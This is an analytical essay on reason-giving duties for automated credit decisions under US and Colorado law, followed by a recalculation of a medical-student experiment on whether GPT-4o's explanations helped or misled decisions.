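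According to *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, businesses must notify people when they encounter an automated decision-making system. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the technology's role. They can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

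Colorado's description of the technology's role gives less information than an ECOA notice, because a business could describe what its system does without giving the principal reasons for the decision. Bowen (2026), a lawyer who advises financial firms, explains that a human reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output and must not simply default to it. The person who asked for the review might not be told those factors. The business must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

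A lender can use its federal notice to satisfy Colorado's notice requirement if it also includes what Colorado requires. Colorado's law does much less for the patient whose insurer won't pay for fenofibrate, because insurers subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, and hospitals and doctors are largely exempt.

These duties start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the same start date. Colorado's Department of Law has now adopted detailed rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they cover decisions about existing loans and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

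Enforcement may be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he or she must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. The Chamber wanted a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

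California's rules on automated decisions, part of its consumer privacy law, also start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027, but they work more like the GDPR. They apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person who asks can learn about the system's logic and how it produced her result, whether the business accepted or refused her. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" and notes that many systems fall outside California's rules because of the privacy law's own limits. That law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules, so the ECOA will often remain a refused borrower's best source of reasons.

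### What reasons are for, and whether notices deliver them

Most of the case for adverse action notices does not depend on their making lenders' decisions more accurate on average. One reason for the notices is that credit files contain mistakes that only the applicant is likely to spot. In a study the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with help from the researchers. A quarter found at least one potentially important error, and about 5% moved into a better risk category after disputing what they found. A notice only invites the applicant to look, without that help. An ECOA reason can also be too coarse to expose a mistake. For example, a lender may give "short credit history" as the reason either because the applicant's history is short or because the bureau has lost her oldest account.

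Reasons also give a person something to contest, but US law provides few ways to do so. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to investigate disputed data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets an applicant sue a lender that broke the law, but it doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider a lawful refusal. Borrowers covered by the EU's credit directive can request this kind of review, and Coloradans will soon be able to as well.

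The most developed argument concerns learning what to change. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outcomes. Roughly, a factor causes an outcome if changing it alone would change the outcome or its probability. People plan for decisions that shape their lives, for instance by studying for the right degree or driving carefully to keep their insurance cheap, but they can't do this if they don't know which factors count. Vaassen argues that this harm remains even if the system is accurate, fair and open to appeal, so people still need explanations.

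Vaassen's standard is no stricter for AI than for people, despite the common objection that we accept decisions from people whose brains we don't understand and medicines whose mechanisms nobody fully knows. A rejected job applicant who learns that her references were unconvincing knows what to improve without any neuroscience, and a causal explanation of an algorithm can be equally coarse.

If Vaassen is right, a notice after a refusal comes late. Someone planning to apply for a loan next year and someone the lender has just approved both want to know now which factors will matter. Vaassen's argument supports telling everyone in advance how decisions work at least as strongly as it supports explaining individual refusals.

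It is doubtful that notices teach people what to change. O'Shaughnessy reports that some analysts find them rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, and the scoring example shows how an accurate notice can lead an applicant to make changes that won't be enough. The best experimental evidence concerns scores rather than reasons. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received emails encouraging them to look at their credit score. Those who received the emails fell behind on payments slightly less often. This suggests that people can respond to feedback about their credit, but it doesn't show what a list of reasons would add.

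Congress also wanted notices to deter discrimination. A Senate report from 1976 predicted that creditors who know "they must explain their decisions" would be discouraged from discriminating. Any deterrent effect would come before anyone applies. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender who said that developers choosing variables have to ask themselves whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. The rules may also lead lenders to prefer models that are easier to interpret. Approved applicants would benefit too, because a lender usually builds one model for everybody.

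Notices are much worse at exposing discrimination that has already happened. An applicant who reads "time in current job" can't see how the lender treated other people with the same job history, or whether the factor mostly excludes women returning from childcare. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. Finding such patterns takes data on many applicants, so it is a job for audits of lenders' models.

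A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made it harder for applicants to challenge a refusal based on a suspicious factor. The rule ended liability under Regulation B for neutral criteria that merely have unequal effects. The new commentary, quoted by Greenberg Traurig, covers such criteria only when they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people. A refusal notice can name the factor without revealing that intention. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers are challenging the rule in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

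Finally, one may think that a bank owes an honest answer to a person it turns down, whether or not she can use it. No study of borrowers' behaviour could refute this view. It does affect what a notice should contain, because a lender that picks a reason for how well it reads shows the applicant little respect, even if the reason is true.

### The approved applicant with a poor offer

Now suppose the woman scores 101 instead of 68. The lender approves her at 19% interest, while its best customers pay 11%. Over five years she will pay about $2,500 more on her $10,000 loan than they would. The ECOA does not entitle her to reasons, even if the difference came from an error in her file or a factor she could have changed before applying.

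The FCRA fills only part of this gap. If the lender used a credit report and sends a risk-based pricing notice, she may learn which factors lowered her credit score. But if the lender set her rate with its own model, the notice won't tell her that her time in the job raised it. Colorado's trigger is wider because it includes materially worse prices and terms. A worse price probably has to be bad enough to affect a person's access to the service, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as introduced, counted only prices likely to limit, delay or effectively deny that access.

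A lender can't hide a refusal, but it can avoid refusing an applicant by offering her credit on poor terms. If she accepts, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't require the lender to give her reasons. Avoiding that requirement is unlikely to be lenders' main motive for such offers, but the rule does nothing to discourage them.

A borrower paying 19% may assume that everyone does and never find out that her offer was poor. An automatic notice is therefore arguably more useful to her than to someone who was refused and can at least ask why. A rule could require lenders to give principal reasons whenever they offer terms materially worse than their best, using the comparison that the FCRA already requires. Lenders would then explain a larger share of their decisions, perhaps much larger, and their choice of method for ranking reasons would affect many more people.

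## The medical student experiment: explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Most legal duties to give reasons apply after someone has made a decision. Khanna and colleagues tested whether showing explanations beforehand leads to better decisions. They found that explanations helped medical students when the AI was right, hurt them when it was wrong, and helped slightly overall. These averages are reasonably well supported, but the paper's account of why this happened and who lost out is less well supported.

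### How the experiment worked

The participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a school affiliated with Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan, China. Each answered 15 exam-style questions, such as which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The questions came from a bank of 817 cases used in Chinese medical education. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the full bank correctly. The students got 61.7% right in a preliminary test without AI, so its advice could improve their scores.

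All the students received AI advice in one of four versions. About half saw a single recommended option, and the rest saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. About half of each group also saw a short explanation. Students drew cards to determine their version and kept it for all 15 questions.

For each question, a student first spread 100 percentage points over the five options. She then saw a certainty score, the sum of her squared probabilities, which runs from 0.2 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. Before seeing the AI's advice, she predicted what her score would be after seeing it. She then read the advice, spread her 100 points again, and learned the correct answer.

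Each of these three reports could earn up to 2 yuan. For the first and last, the payment fell with the squared distance between the student's probabilities and the truth. A student who put 100% on one option earned 2 yuan if she was right and nothing if she was wrong, while spreading the probabilities evenly earned 1.20 yuan whatever the answer. Students therefore earned the most on average by reporting their beliefs honestly. For example, someone who thinks one drug has a 70% chance of being correct and another has 30% earns 1.58 yuan on average by reporting those numbers, but only 1.40 by claiming to be certain of the first. The researchers didn't show students the formula but told them that honest answers paid best. Students earned an average of 108 yuan, about $15, and the researchers gave money to ALS patients according to how well the students did.

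### Accuracy with and without explanations

Khanna and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability a student assigns to the correct option after seeing the advice, so an accuracy of 87.4% doesn't mean that 87.4% of students chose correctly.

| AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Effect in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 (4.9 to 7.7) |
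| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8) |

The net effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 3.3 points. A regression that allows for differences between students gives similar effects of +6.0 and −4.4. The second is less certain, with an interval from −8.6 to −0.3.

This measure of accuracy makes explanations look more helpful than they are, because it gives students higher scores for being too certain. Suppose a student correctly believes that one option has an 80% chance of being right and another has 20%. Her expected accuracy is 68% if she reports those probabilities and 80% if she assigns 100% to the first option. An explanation that made her more certain without teaching her anything would therefore appear to make her more accurate. Explanations did make students more certain, raising the average certainty score from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when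 it was wrong.

The payment rule gives a fairer comparison because it penalises excess certainty. A student's payment for her final answer equals 1 plus twice her accuracy minus her certainty score, so the published averages are enough to calculate the average payment. Explanations raised the average payment by about 0.09 yuan when the AI was right and lowered it by about 0.14 yuan when the AI was wrong. The net gain is about 0.03 yuan on a scale from 0 to 2, roughly half of what the rise in accuracy alone would have produced. If these effects stayed the same, the gains and losses from explanations would cancel out with an AI that was right only 44% of the time on the paper's measure, but about 60% of the time under the payment rule.

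The payment score was also the registered measure of accuracy in the experiment's public plan, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025). According to the plan, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.14 to 0.17 points in that score, several times the net gain. The plan didn't list separate results for right and wrong advice among its main outcomes, although that is an obvious comparison.

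The estimated harm from wrong advice may also come from just four of GPT-4o's mistakes. The numbers of decisions in the paper fit a design in which every student received right advice on 11 questions and wrong advice on four, and the paper's description suggests that all the students answered the same 15 questions. The confidence intervals account for differences between students, but not for the possibility that other mistakes would have been more or less convincing.

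### The advice did more than the explanation

The effect of an explanation depended heavily on whether the student's first answer was right, meaning she had given the highest probability to the correct option. The figures for accuracy before advice in the table below come from Khanna, Wang and colleagues' earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
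|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When students started out right and the AI was wrong, the advice alone cut their accuracy by 44 points, and an explanation cut it by another 14. A rule that hides only the explanation would still show the recommendation, which caused most of the damage. Students who started out wrong gained 66 points from correct advice and another 14 from the explanation.

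The averages also imply that students' first answers were right in about 60% of cases when the AI was right, but in only about 30% when it was wrong. The students and the AI tended to fail on the same questions. Students who received wrong advice had therefore usually answered incorrectly already and had no correct answer to lose, so a loss of 14 points among students who started out right becomes a loss of about 5 points overall.

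### Single answers and probabilities

Khanna and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points (standard error 2.4) among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points (standard error 2.1) among those who saw a single answer. The standard error measures the uncertainty from sampling. The loss was larger with probabilities, even though they show that the AI is unsure and might be expected to protect students from a persuasive mistake. But the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

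This result also doesn't show that hospitals should hide the probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities with an explanation put 11.6% on the correct answer, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single answer and no explanation. They also did better when the AI was right, at 91.7% against 89.0%. The second option on the AI's list was presumably sometimes correct. If so, the two formats carry different information, although Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that they carry the same information.

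### Confident students and competent students

Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by the accuracy of their first answers, which they call competence, and by how certain the students were of those answers. The table gives the effect of explanations in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The net effects follow from the other two columns, and their standard errors are approximate.

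| Student's first answers | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 (1.1) | −5.9 (3.3) | +2.1 (1.2) |
| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 (1.9) | −12.4 (4.9) | −0.7 (1.9) |
| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 (2.7) | −3.7 (3.6) | +9.9 (2.2) |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 (1.3) | −3.0 (1.8) | +2.7 (1.1) |

Students who were confident but often wrong clearly gained the most from explanations. The net effect on "humble experts", the students who were more accurate but unsure, is uncertain. Wrong advice with an explanation hurt them badly, but their net loss of 0.7 points is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of 3, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that explanations harm them. The paper's concluding discussion also contradicts this result by reporting a gain of 1.0 point for the same group, the figure from the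 earlier draft.

The appendix has a similar problem. It lists a net loss of 2.0 points for the most accurate quarter of students, but the effects it gives for them, +4.2 and −10.0, work out to a net gain of 0.4. A regression on all the students suggests that explanations helped the more accurate half about 3.4 points less than the other half (standard error 2.0). That is some evidence that good students benefit less, but no group clearly loses on balance. The difference between benefiting less and losing matters because Khanna and colleagues later rank a competence-based rule, which withholds explanations from better doctors, above a universal mandate.

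### A model of persuasive explanations

To explain these results, Khanna and colleagues modify Bayes' rule for revising beliefs. In their model, the AI names the correct option with probability 0.73. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other four, so each has a probability of 0.27/4, or 0.0675. Suppose a student puts 30% on an option and the AI then recommends it. An ideal reasoner's new belief in that option is

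0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 0.82.

An explanation multiplies the weight on the recommended option by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. If λq is 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.65 and the student's belief becomes

0.30 × 0.73 × 1.65 / (0.30 × 0.73 × 1.65 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 0.88.

The six extra points make her more accurate if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, some of them are taken from her belief in the correct option. Suppose she started with 50% on the correct option, 30% on the one the AI wrongly recommends and 20% on the rest. Her belief in the correct option would fall to 13% after the advice alone and to 8% with the explanation, close to the experiment's averages of 14.3% and 9.4%.

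The fall from 50% to 13% involves no mistake in reasoning, because sound evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer. For the same reason, the experiment's main result, that explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, doesn't by itself show that explanations misled anyone. The same pattern would appear if students had been giving the advice too little weight and explanations moved them towards the right amount. Whether explanations caused over-reliance therefore depends on how much weight the students were already giving the advice.

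### How much over-reliance explanations caused

Khanna and colleagues estimate that weight by running the formula backwards. From a student's beliefs before and after the advice, they calculate how accurate an ideal reasoner would have to think the AI was to make the same change. Their worked example has an error. They say that moving from 30% to 85% implies an AI accuracy of about 85%, but their formula gives 77%, only about 4 points above the AI's true accuracy. A student would have to move to about 91% to imply 85%. The error makes ordinary updating look like serious over-reliance, although it needn't affect the results they calculated from the data.

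According to the paper's abstract, participants treated AI with explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. That figure covers only cases where the AI was right. In those cases, implied accuracy was 83.9% without explanations and 88.2% with them, so explanations caused 4.3 of the 15.2 points. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%, causing 3.4 of the 6.2 points of over-reliance.

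The comparison with 73% is also misleading when right and wrong advice are separated. A student who can sometimes tell when the AI is right should give it more weight in those cases, but the method counts this skill as over-reliance. Across all the questions, implied accuracy averaged about 82% without explanations and 86% with them. The students did rely on the AI too much, but mostly for reasons other than the explanations.

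One possible reason is that the instructions described the AI only as more than 70% accurate, so a student could reasonably have guessed 80%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, suggests that people give an AI's advice more weight when they believe it is more accurate. High guesses could therefore account for much of the over-reliance that existed without explanations. They can't account for the extra 4 points, since the instructions gave both groups the same figure.

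Explanations also raised students' expectations of the AI. Khanna and colleagues calculate how much of her remaining uncertainty each student expected the AI to remove, using the certainty score she predicted before seeing the advice. On questions where the AI was right, students due to see an explanation expected the AI to remove 81.5%, compared with 78.2% for the others.

### Whether right and wrong explanations were equally persuasive

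Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that an explanation for a wrong answer seems as good, on average, as one for a right answer. They argue that this must be so because the AI writes its explanation to fit its answer, without any indication of whether the answer is correct. But to justify the wrong drug, the AI may have to leave out a symptom or cite a guideline that doesn't fit, and the student, who has also read the case, may notice.

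The questionnaire asked students about their attitudes to AI but not how convincing the explanations were, and the paper doesn't compare the texts of right and wrong explanations. The earlier draft states that they "do not differ significantly in the richness of content", but it gives no measurements to support this.

The students' behaviour provides some indirect evidence for the assumption. An explanation raised a student's accuracy by about 14 points when the student was wrong and the AI was right, and lowered it by about 14 points when the student was right and the AI was wrong. We would expect this if explanations added about the same weight to any advice. The average increases in implied accuracy, 4.3 and 3.4 points, are also similar.

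The results are less consistent when split by format. Among students who saw a single answer, explanations raised implied accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 1.4 points when it was wrong. Among those who saw probabilities, explanations raised it by 4.2 points when the AI was right and by 8.0 points when it was wrong. The effect was therefore 5.7 points higher for right advice with single answers, but 3.8 points higher for wrong advice with probabilities. Each difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain either one, and the data neither confirm nor refute the assumption. The paper's tables also give different counts of decisions with wrong advice in the probability format, with 516 in the accuracy results and 649 in the over-reliance results.

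Khanna and colleagues also claim that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But wrong advice contradicted students' first answers more often, and accepting advice one disagrees with takes a bigger revision. Explanations don't seem to have helped students spot mistakes, but they probably didn't make students much worse at it.

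Other studies suggest that explanations aren't always equally persuasive when the AI is right and when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations users rated unhelpful mostly accompanied wrong answers. On questions from the US law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations increased both agreement with right advice and recovery from wrong advice, so they did more than add weight to whatever the AI recommended. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance without improving average accuracy. The effect probably depends a good deal on whether readers can check the reasoning themselves.

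### Students and practising doctors

Khanna and colleagues expect practising doctors to be more susceptible than students because doctors are short of time. Most of the available evidence suggests the opposite. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), more able and more senior medical students were less likely to follow AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors.

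Studies of doctors disagree on whether explanations help. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that physicians in the dermatology study did best with a prediction and no explanation. But in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that step-by-step explanations made radiologists 7.2 percentage points more accurate than a diagnosis alone. Radiologists in both groups followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from better advice, because the AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't.

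Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may matter as much as their experience. The students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment always answered first. In the dermatology study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, especially when it came with an explanation. A hospital system that shows its recommendation as soon as a doctor opens the file could therefore cause more over-reliance than the student experiment did.

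The students also learned the correct answer after every question, an advantage doctors often lack. A doctor who prescribes the wrong lipid-lowering drug may not find out for years, if at all. Khanna and colleagues list the lack of opportunities to learn as a limitation, but this feedback could have made a student who had just followed a persuasive mistake more careful with the next one. The paper doesn't report whether the effect of explanations faded over the 15 questions.

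It is unclear how far the benefits generalise, even among students. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

### An older model

The students took part in early 2025 and received advice from GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. A more accurate AI makes the harmful cases rarer. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the effects of explanations stayed the same, the net effect would rise from 3.3 to 5.7 points.

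The effects would probably change with a more accurate model. Students who treated the AI as 88% accurate relied too much on GPT-4o, but they would rely too little on a model that was right 95% of the time. An explanation that made them trust that model more would correct an error. A better model's mistakes may also be harder to catch. Khanna and colleagues predict that as models improve, explanations will become more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, but an experiment with a single model can't test that.

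## The welfare comparison from that experiment, recalculated

Khanna and colleagues claim in their abstract that selective explanation is worth 43% more than a universal mandate. That comparison contains an error, and correcting it puts the universal mandate ahead of both selective rules. The recalculation uses only their published figures, but it doesn't appear in their paper.

### The published figures

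Khanna and colleagues calculate the welfare gain from a rule, compared with never showing explanations, as

W = μΔ⁺ + (1 − μ)Δ⁻

Here μ is the probability that the AI is right (0.73), Δ⁺ is the effect of explanations on accuracy when it is right, and Δ⁻ is the effect when it is wrong. To put a value on the gain, they assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error. Their results, with standard errors in brackets, are:

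| Rule | Effect when AI is right | Effect when AI is wrong | Gain in points | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mandate | +6.3 (0.8) | −4.9 (1.6) | +3.3 (1.3) | $1.82 billion |
| Confidence-based | +6.8 (0.9) | −2.5 (1.9) | +4.4 (1.4) | $2.42 billion |
| Competence-based | +7.6 (2.7) | −3.4 (3.6) | +4.7 (2.1) | $2.59 billion |
| First-best | +6.3 (0.8) | 0 | +6.3 (0.8) | $3.47 billion |

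The competence-based rule here shows explanations only to the less accurate half of the students. The first-best rule shows them only when the AI is right. This second rule can't be used in practice, because a system that could detect its wrong answers would change them, but it sets an upper limit for the other rules.

Khanna and colleagues derive three proposals from this table. Regulators should let developers hide explanations when the AI's confidence is low. They should also allow systems that adjust explanations to each doctor's skill, judged by past performance or certification, which would mean changing privacy rules so that hospitals can track performance. Finally, they should require developers to show in randomised trials that explanations improve decisions in the settings where doctors will use them, instead of prescribing a form of transparency.

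The paper dates from December 2025. RePEc, a catalogue of economics papers, lists no revised version, so these appear to be the latest figures.

### Gains per explained case

The confidence-based rule's 4.4-point gain applies only to cases where an explanation appears. This follows from the arithmetic, because 0.744 × 6.8 − 0.256 × 2.5 comes to 4.4, and 74.4% is the AI's accuracy above the confidence threshold, not its overall accuracy. According to the table's notes, students see an explanation in 52% of cases under this rule, so they gain nothing in the other 48%. Similarly, the competence-based rule's 4.7-point gain applies only to the less accurate half of the students, and the other half gain nothing.

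To compare the rules across all cases, we have to multiply each gain by the share explained:

| Rule | Gain per explained case | Share explained | Gain across all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mandate | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Confidence-based | 4.4 | 52% | about 2.3 |
| Competence-based | 4.7 | 50% | about 2.3 |
| First-best | 6.3 | 73% | 4.6 |

The first-best figure has the same problem. Explanations add 6.3 points when the AI is right, but it is right in only 73% of cases, so the first-best gain under the paper's own formula is 0.73 × 6.3, or 4.6 points. In the published table, the competence-based rule gains 4.7 points, which is more than perfect foresight could achieve. The universal mandate achieves 71% of the first-best gain, not the 52% the paper reports.

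Khanna and colleagues' earlier draft correctly gives the first-best gain as 4.4 points, based on a slightly smaller effect. It also includes a voluntary adoption rule, under which doctors choose whether to have explanations and 65% do. The draft multiplies the effects by 65% and reports a gain of 2.1 points, the lowest of any rule that shows explanations. It doesn't make the same kind of adjustment for the competence-based rule, whose gain would fall from 4.0 points to 2.0, slightly below that of voluntary adoption.

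The dollar values are a hundred times too small. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses would prevent 16.5 million errors. At $11,000 per error, that would save about $182 billion, not $1.82 billion. This mistake affects every rule by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. With both corrections, the universal mandate is worth about $55 billion a year more than either selective rule.

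None of these sums deserves much weight. The accuracy figures measure students' stated probabilities, not their choices, so a gain of 3.3 points doesn't mean 3.3 more patients per hundred get the right drug. Khanna and colleagues also take the $11,000 from a study of US malpractice claims and apply it to the whole world.

The notes to the table also describe the first-best rule as withholding both the advice and the explanation when the AI is wrong. That rule would be much better, because wrong advice without an explanation cut students' accuracy from about 28% to 14%. Withholding the advice would add nearly 4 points across all cases, bringing the total gain to more than 8 points.

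### When withholding helps

A universal mandate produces everything a selective rule produces, plus the effect of explanations in the cases that the selective rule leaves out. If s is the share explained under the selective rule, then

universal gain = s × (net effect where the rule explains) + (1 − s) × (net effect where it doesn't).

The selective rule keeps the first term and loses the second, so it beats a universal mandate only if the second term is negative, meaning that explanations do more harm than good in the cases where the rule hides them. If explanations help less in those cases but still help, the universal mandate is better. The experiment's published figures imply that explanations would have added about 2 points in the cases that each selective rule leaves out.

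The same reasoning gives a break-even point. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by b points when the AI is right and lowers it by h points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the net effect is pb − (1 − p)h. This is zero when

p = h / (b + h).

Above that probability, showing the explanation helps on average, and below it, hiding the explanation helps. For the students as a whole, it is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. The figures for the four types of student differ widely:

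| Student's first answers | Benefit when AI is right | Harm when AI is wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, confident ("overconfident novices") | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20% |
| Less accurate, unsure | 4.8 | 3.0 | 38% |
| More accurate, confident | 5.0 | 5.9 | 54% |
| More accurate, unsure ("humble experts") | 3.6 | 12.4 | 78% |

Only the humble experts have a break-even point above the AI's actual accuracy of 73%, and that estimate is very uncertain. It would fall to 58% if the benefit were one standard error larger and the harm one standard error smaller.

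The AI recommends atorvastatin with 70% confidence for the man who needs a lipid-lowering drug. If that confidence is calibrated, most doctors who respond like the students should see the explanation, but a doctor who responds like the humble experts would do better without it. A rule with an 80% threshold hides the explanation from all of them.

These break-even points assume that explanations have the same effects whatever the AI's confidence, which may not be true. Explanations for uncertain answers might contain more hedging and persuade people less, or the questions might be harder and people might rely more on the explanations. The effects do seem to vary in the published table, where explanations of wrong answers lowered accuracy by 2.5 points above the confidence threshold and by 4.9 points overall. For those figures to be consistent, explanations below the threshold must have raised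 accuracy by about 5.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 7.3 when it was wrong. That raises the break-even point there to 56%. The AI was still right in about 72% of those cases, so hiding the explanations would have lowered accuracy.

The result also holds if we measure accuracy differently. Under the experiment's payment rule, the break-even point is about 60%, still well below 72%.

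### A threshold that separated very little

The AI was right in 74.4% of cases above the threshold and about 72% of cases below it. This difference of roughly 2 points explains very little of the confidence-based rule's apparent advantage. If the effects of explanations had been the same above the threshold as overall, the gain per explained case would have been 3.4 points instead of 3.3. A little over half of the advantage comes from the smaller harm when the AI was wrong, and most of the rest comes from the larger benefit when it was right.

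Both differences may be due to chance. The standard errors are 0.9 points for the benefit and 1.9 for the harm, and in the published figures about half of the AI's wrong answers fall on each side of the threshold. If the AI made only four mistakes, as the numbers of decisions suggest, the harm comparison would compare two mistakes above the threshold with two below it.

The threshold is also unclear. In the table, explanations appear when the AI's confidence exceeds 85%, but in the notes and the policy proposals, it must exceed the 85th percentile. Only the most confident 15% of outputs are above the 85th percentile, so a rule with that threshold could not have provided explanations in 52% of cases. A threshold of 85% confidence could have, but if the AI's confidence were calibrated, outputs above that threshold would be right more than 85% of the time. An accuracy of 74.4% would mean that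 the AI was badly overconfident. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers obtained the confidence scores.

The earlier draft describes a much sharper threshold, with 45% of cases above it and an accuracy of 91% in those cases. But the AI would still have been right in about 58% of the remaining cases, above the 42% break-even point implied by the draft's own effects. Assuming constant effects, the rule would have gained 2.3 points across all cases, compared with 3.2 for a universal mandate.

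### How well confidence identifies mistakes

Other research suggests that better signals exist, though they often fail on hard questions. Researchers commonly measure a signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, the model that advised the students, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The study compared the confidence GPT-4o gives when asked with its token probability, the probability it assigns internally to the letter of its chosen answer. For each signal, the researchers picked the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

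| Signal from GPT-4o | AUROC | Right above threshold | Right below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 95% | 79% |
| Token probability | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |

Token probability is clearly the better signal, though not every developer makes it available. GPT-4o was still right on 66% of the answers below the token-probability threshold, so hiding explanations for those answers would hurt readers who respond like the average student. It would help readers who respond like the humble experts, whose break-even point is 78%. Using stated confidence to decide which explanations to hide wouldn't help even those readers, because GPT-4o was right on 79% of the answers below that threshold.

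Hiding explanations comes closer to being beneficial with weaker models. Bentegeac and colleagues found that, below the token-probability threshold, GPT-3.5 was right 45% of the time and Google's small Gemma 2-9b 43%. Both figures are close to the average break-even point of 44%, so it would hardly matter whether readers saw the explanations.

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a small model called Qwen2.5-7B answered 56% of English medical exam questions correctly. It was right 90% of the time among the 20% of answers in which it was most confident, and about 48% of the time among the rest. Because 48% is slightly above the break-even point, explaining only the most confident answers would hide many useful explanations. A threshold suited to deciding when doctors can trust an answer is therefore too high for deciding when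 to explain one.

The same study shows why calibration alone isn't enough. The models were overconfident, and adjusting one number in their probability calculation removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. But a model that is right 73% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 73% confidence for every answer, and then no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

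*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) examined whether a model can use its confidence to decide when to look up medical documents. The model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones on two easier sets of questions, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.89, but not on a much harder set, where the model got only 14.8% right.

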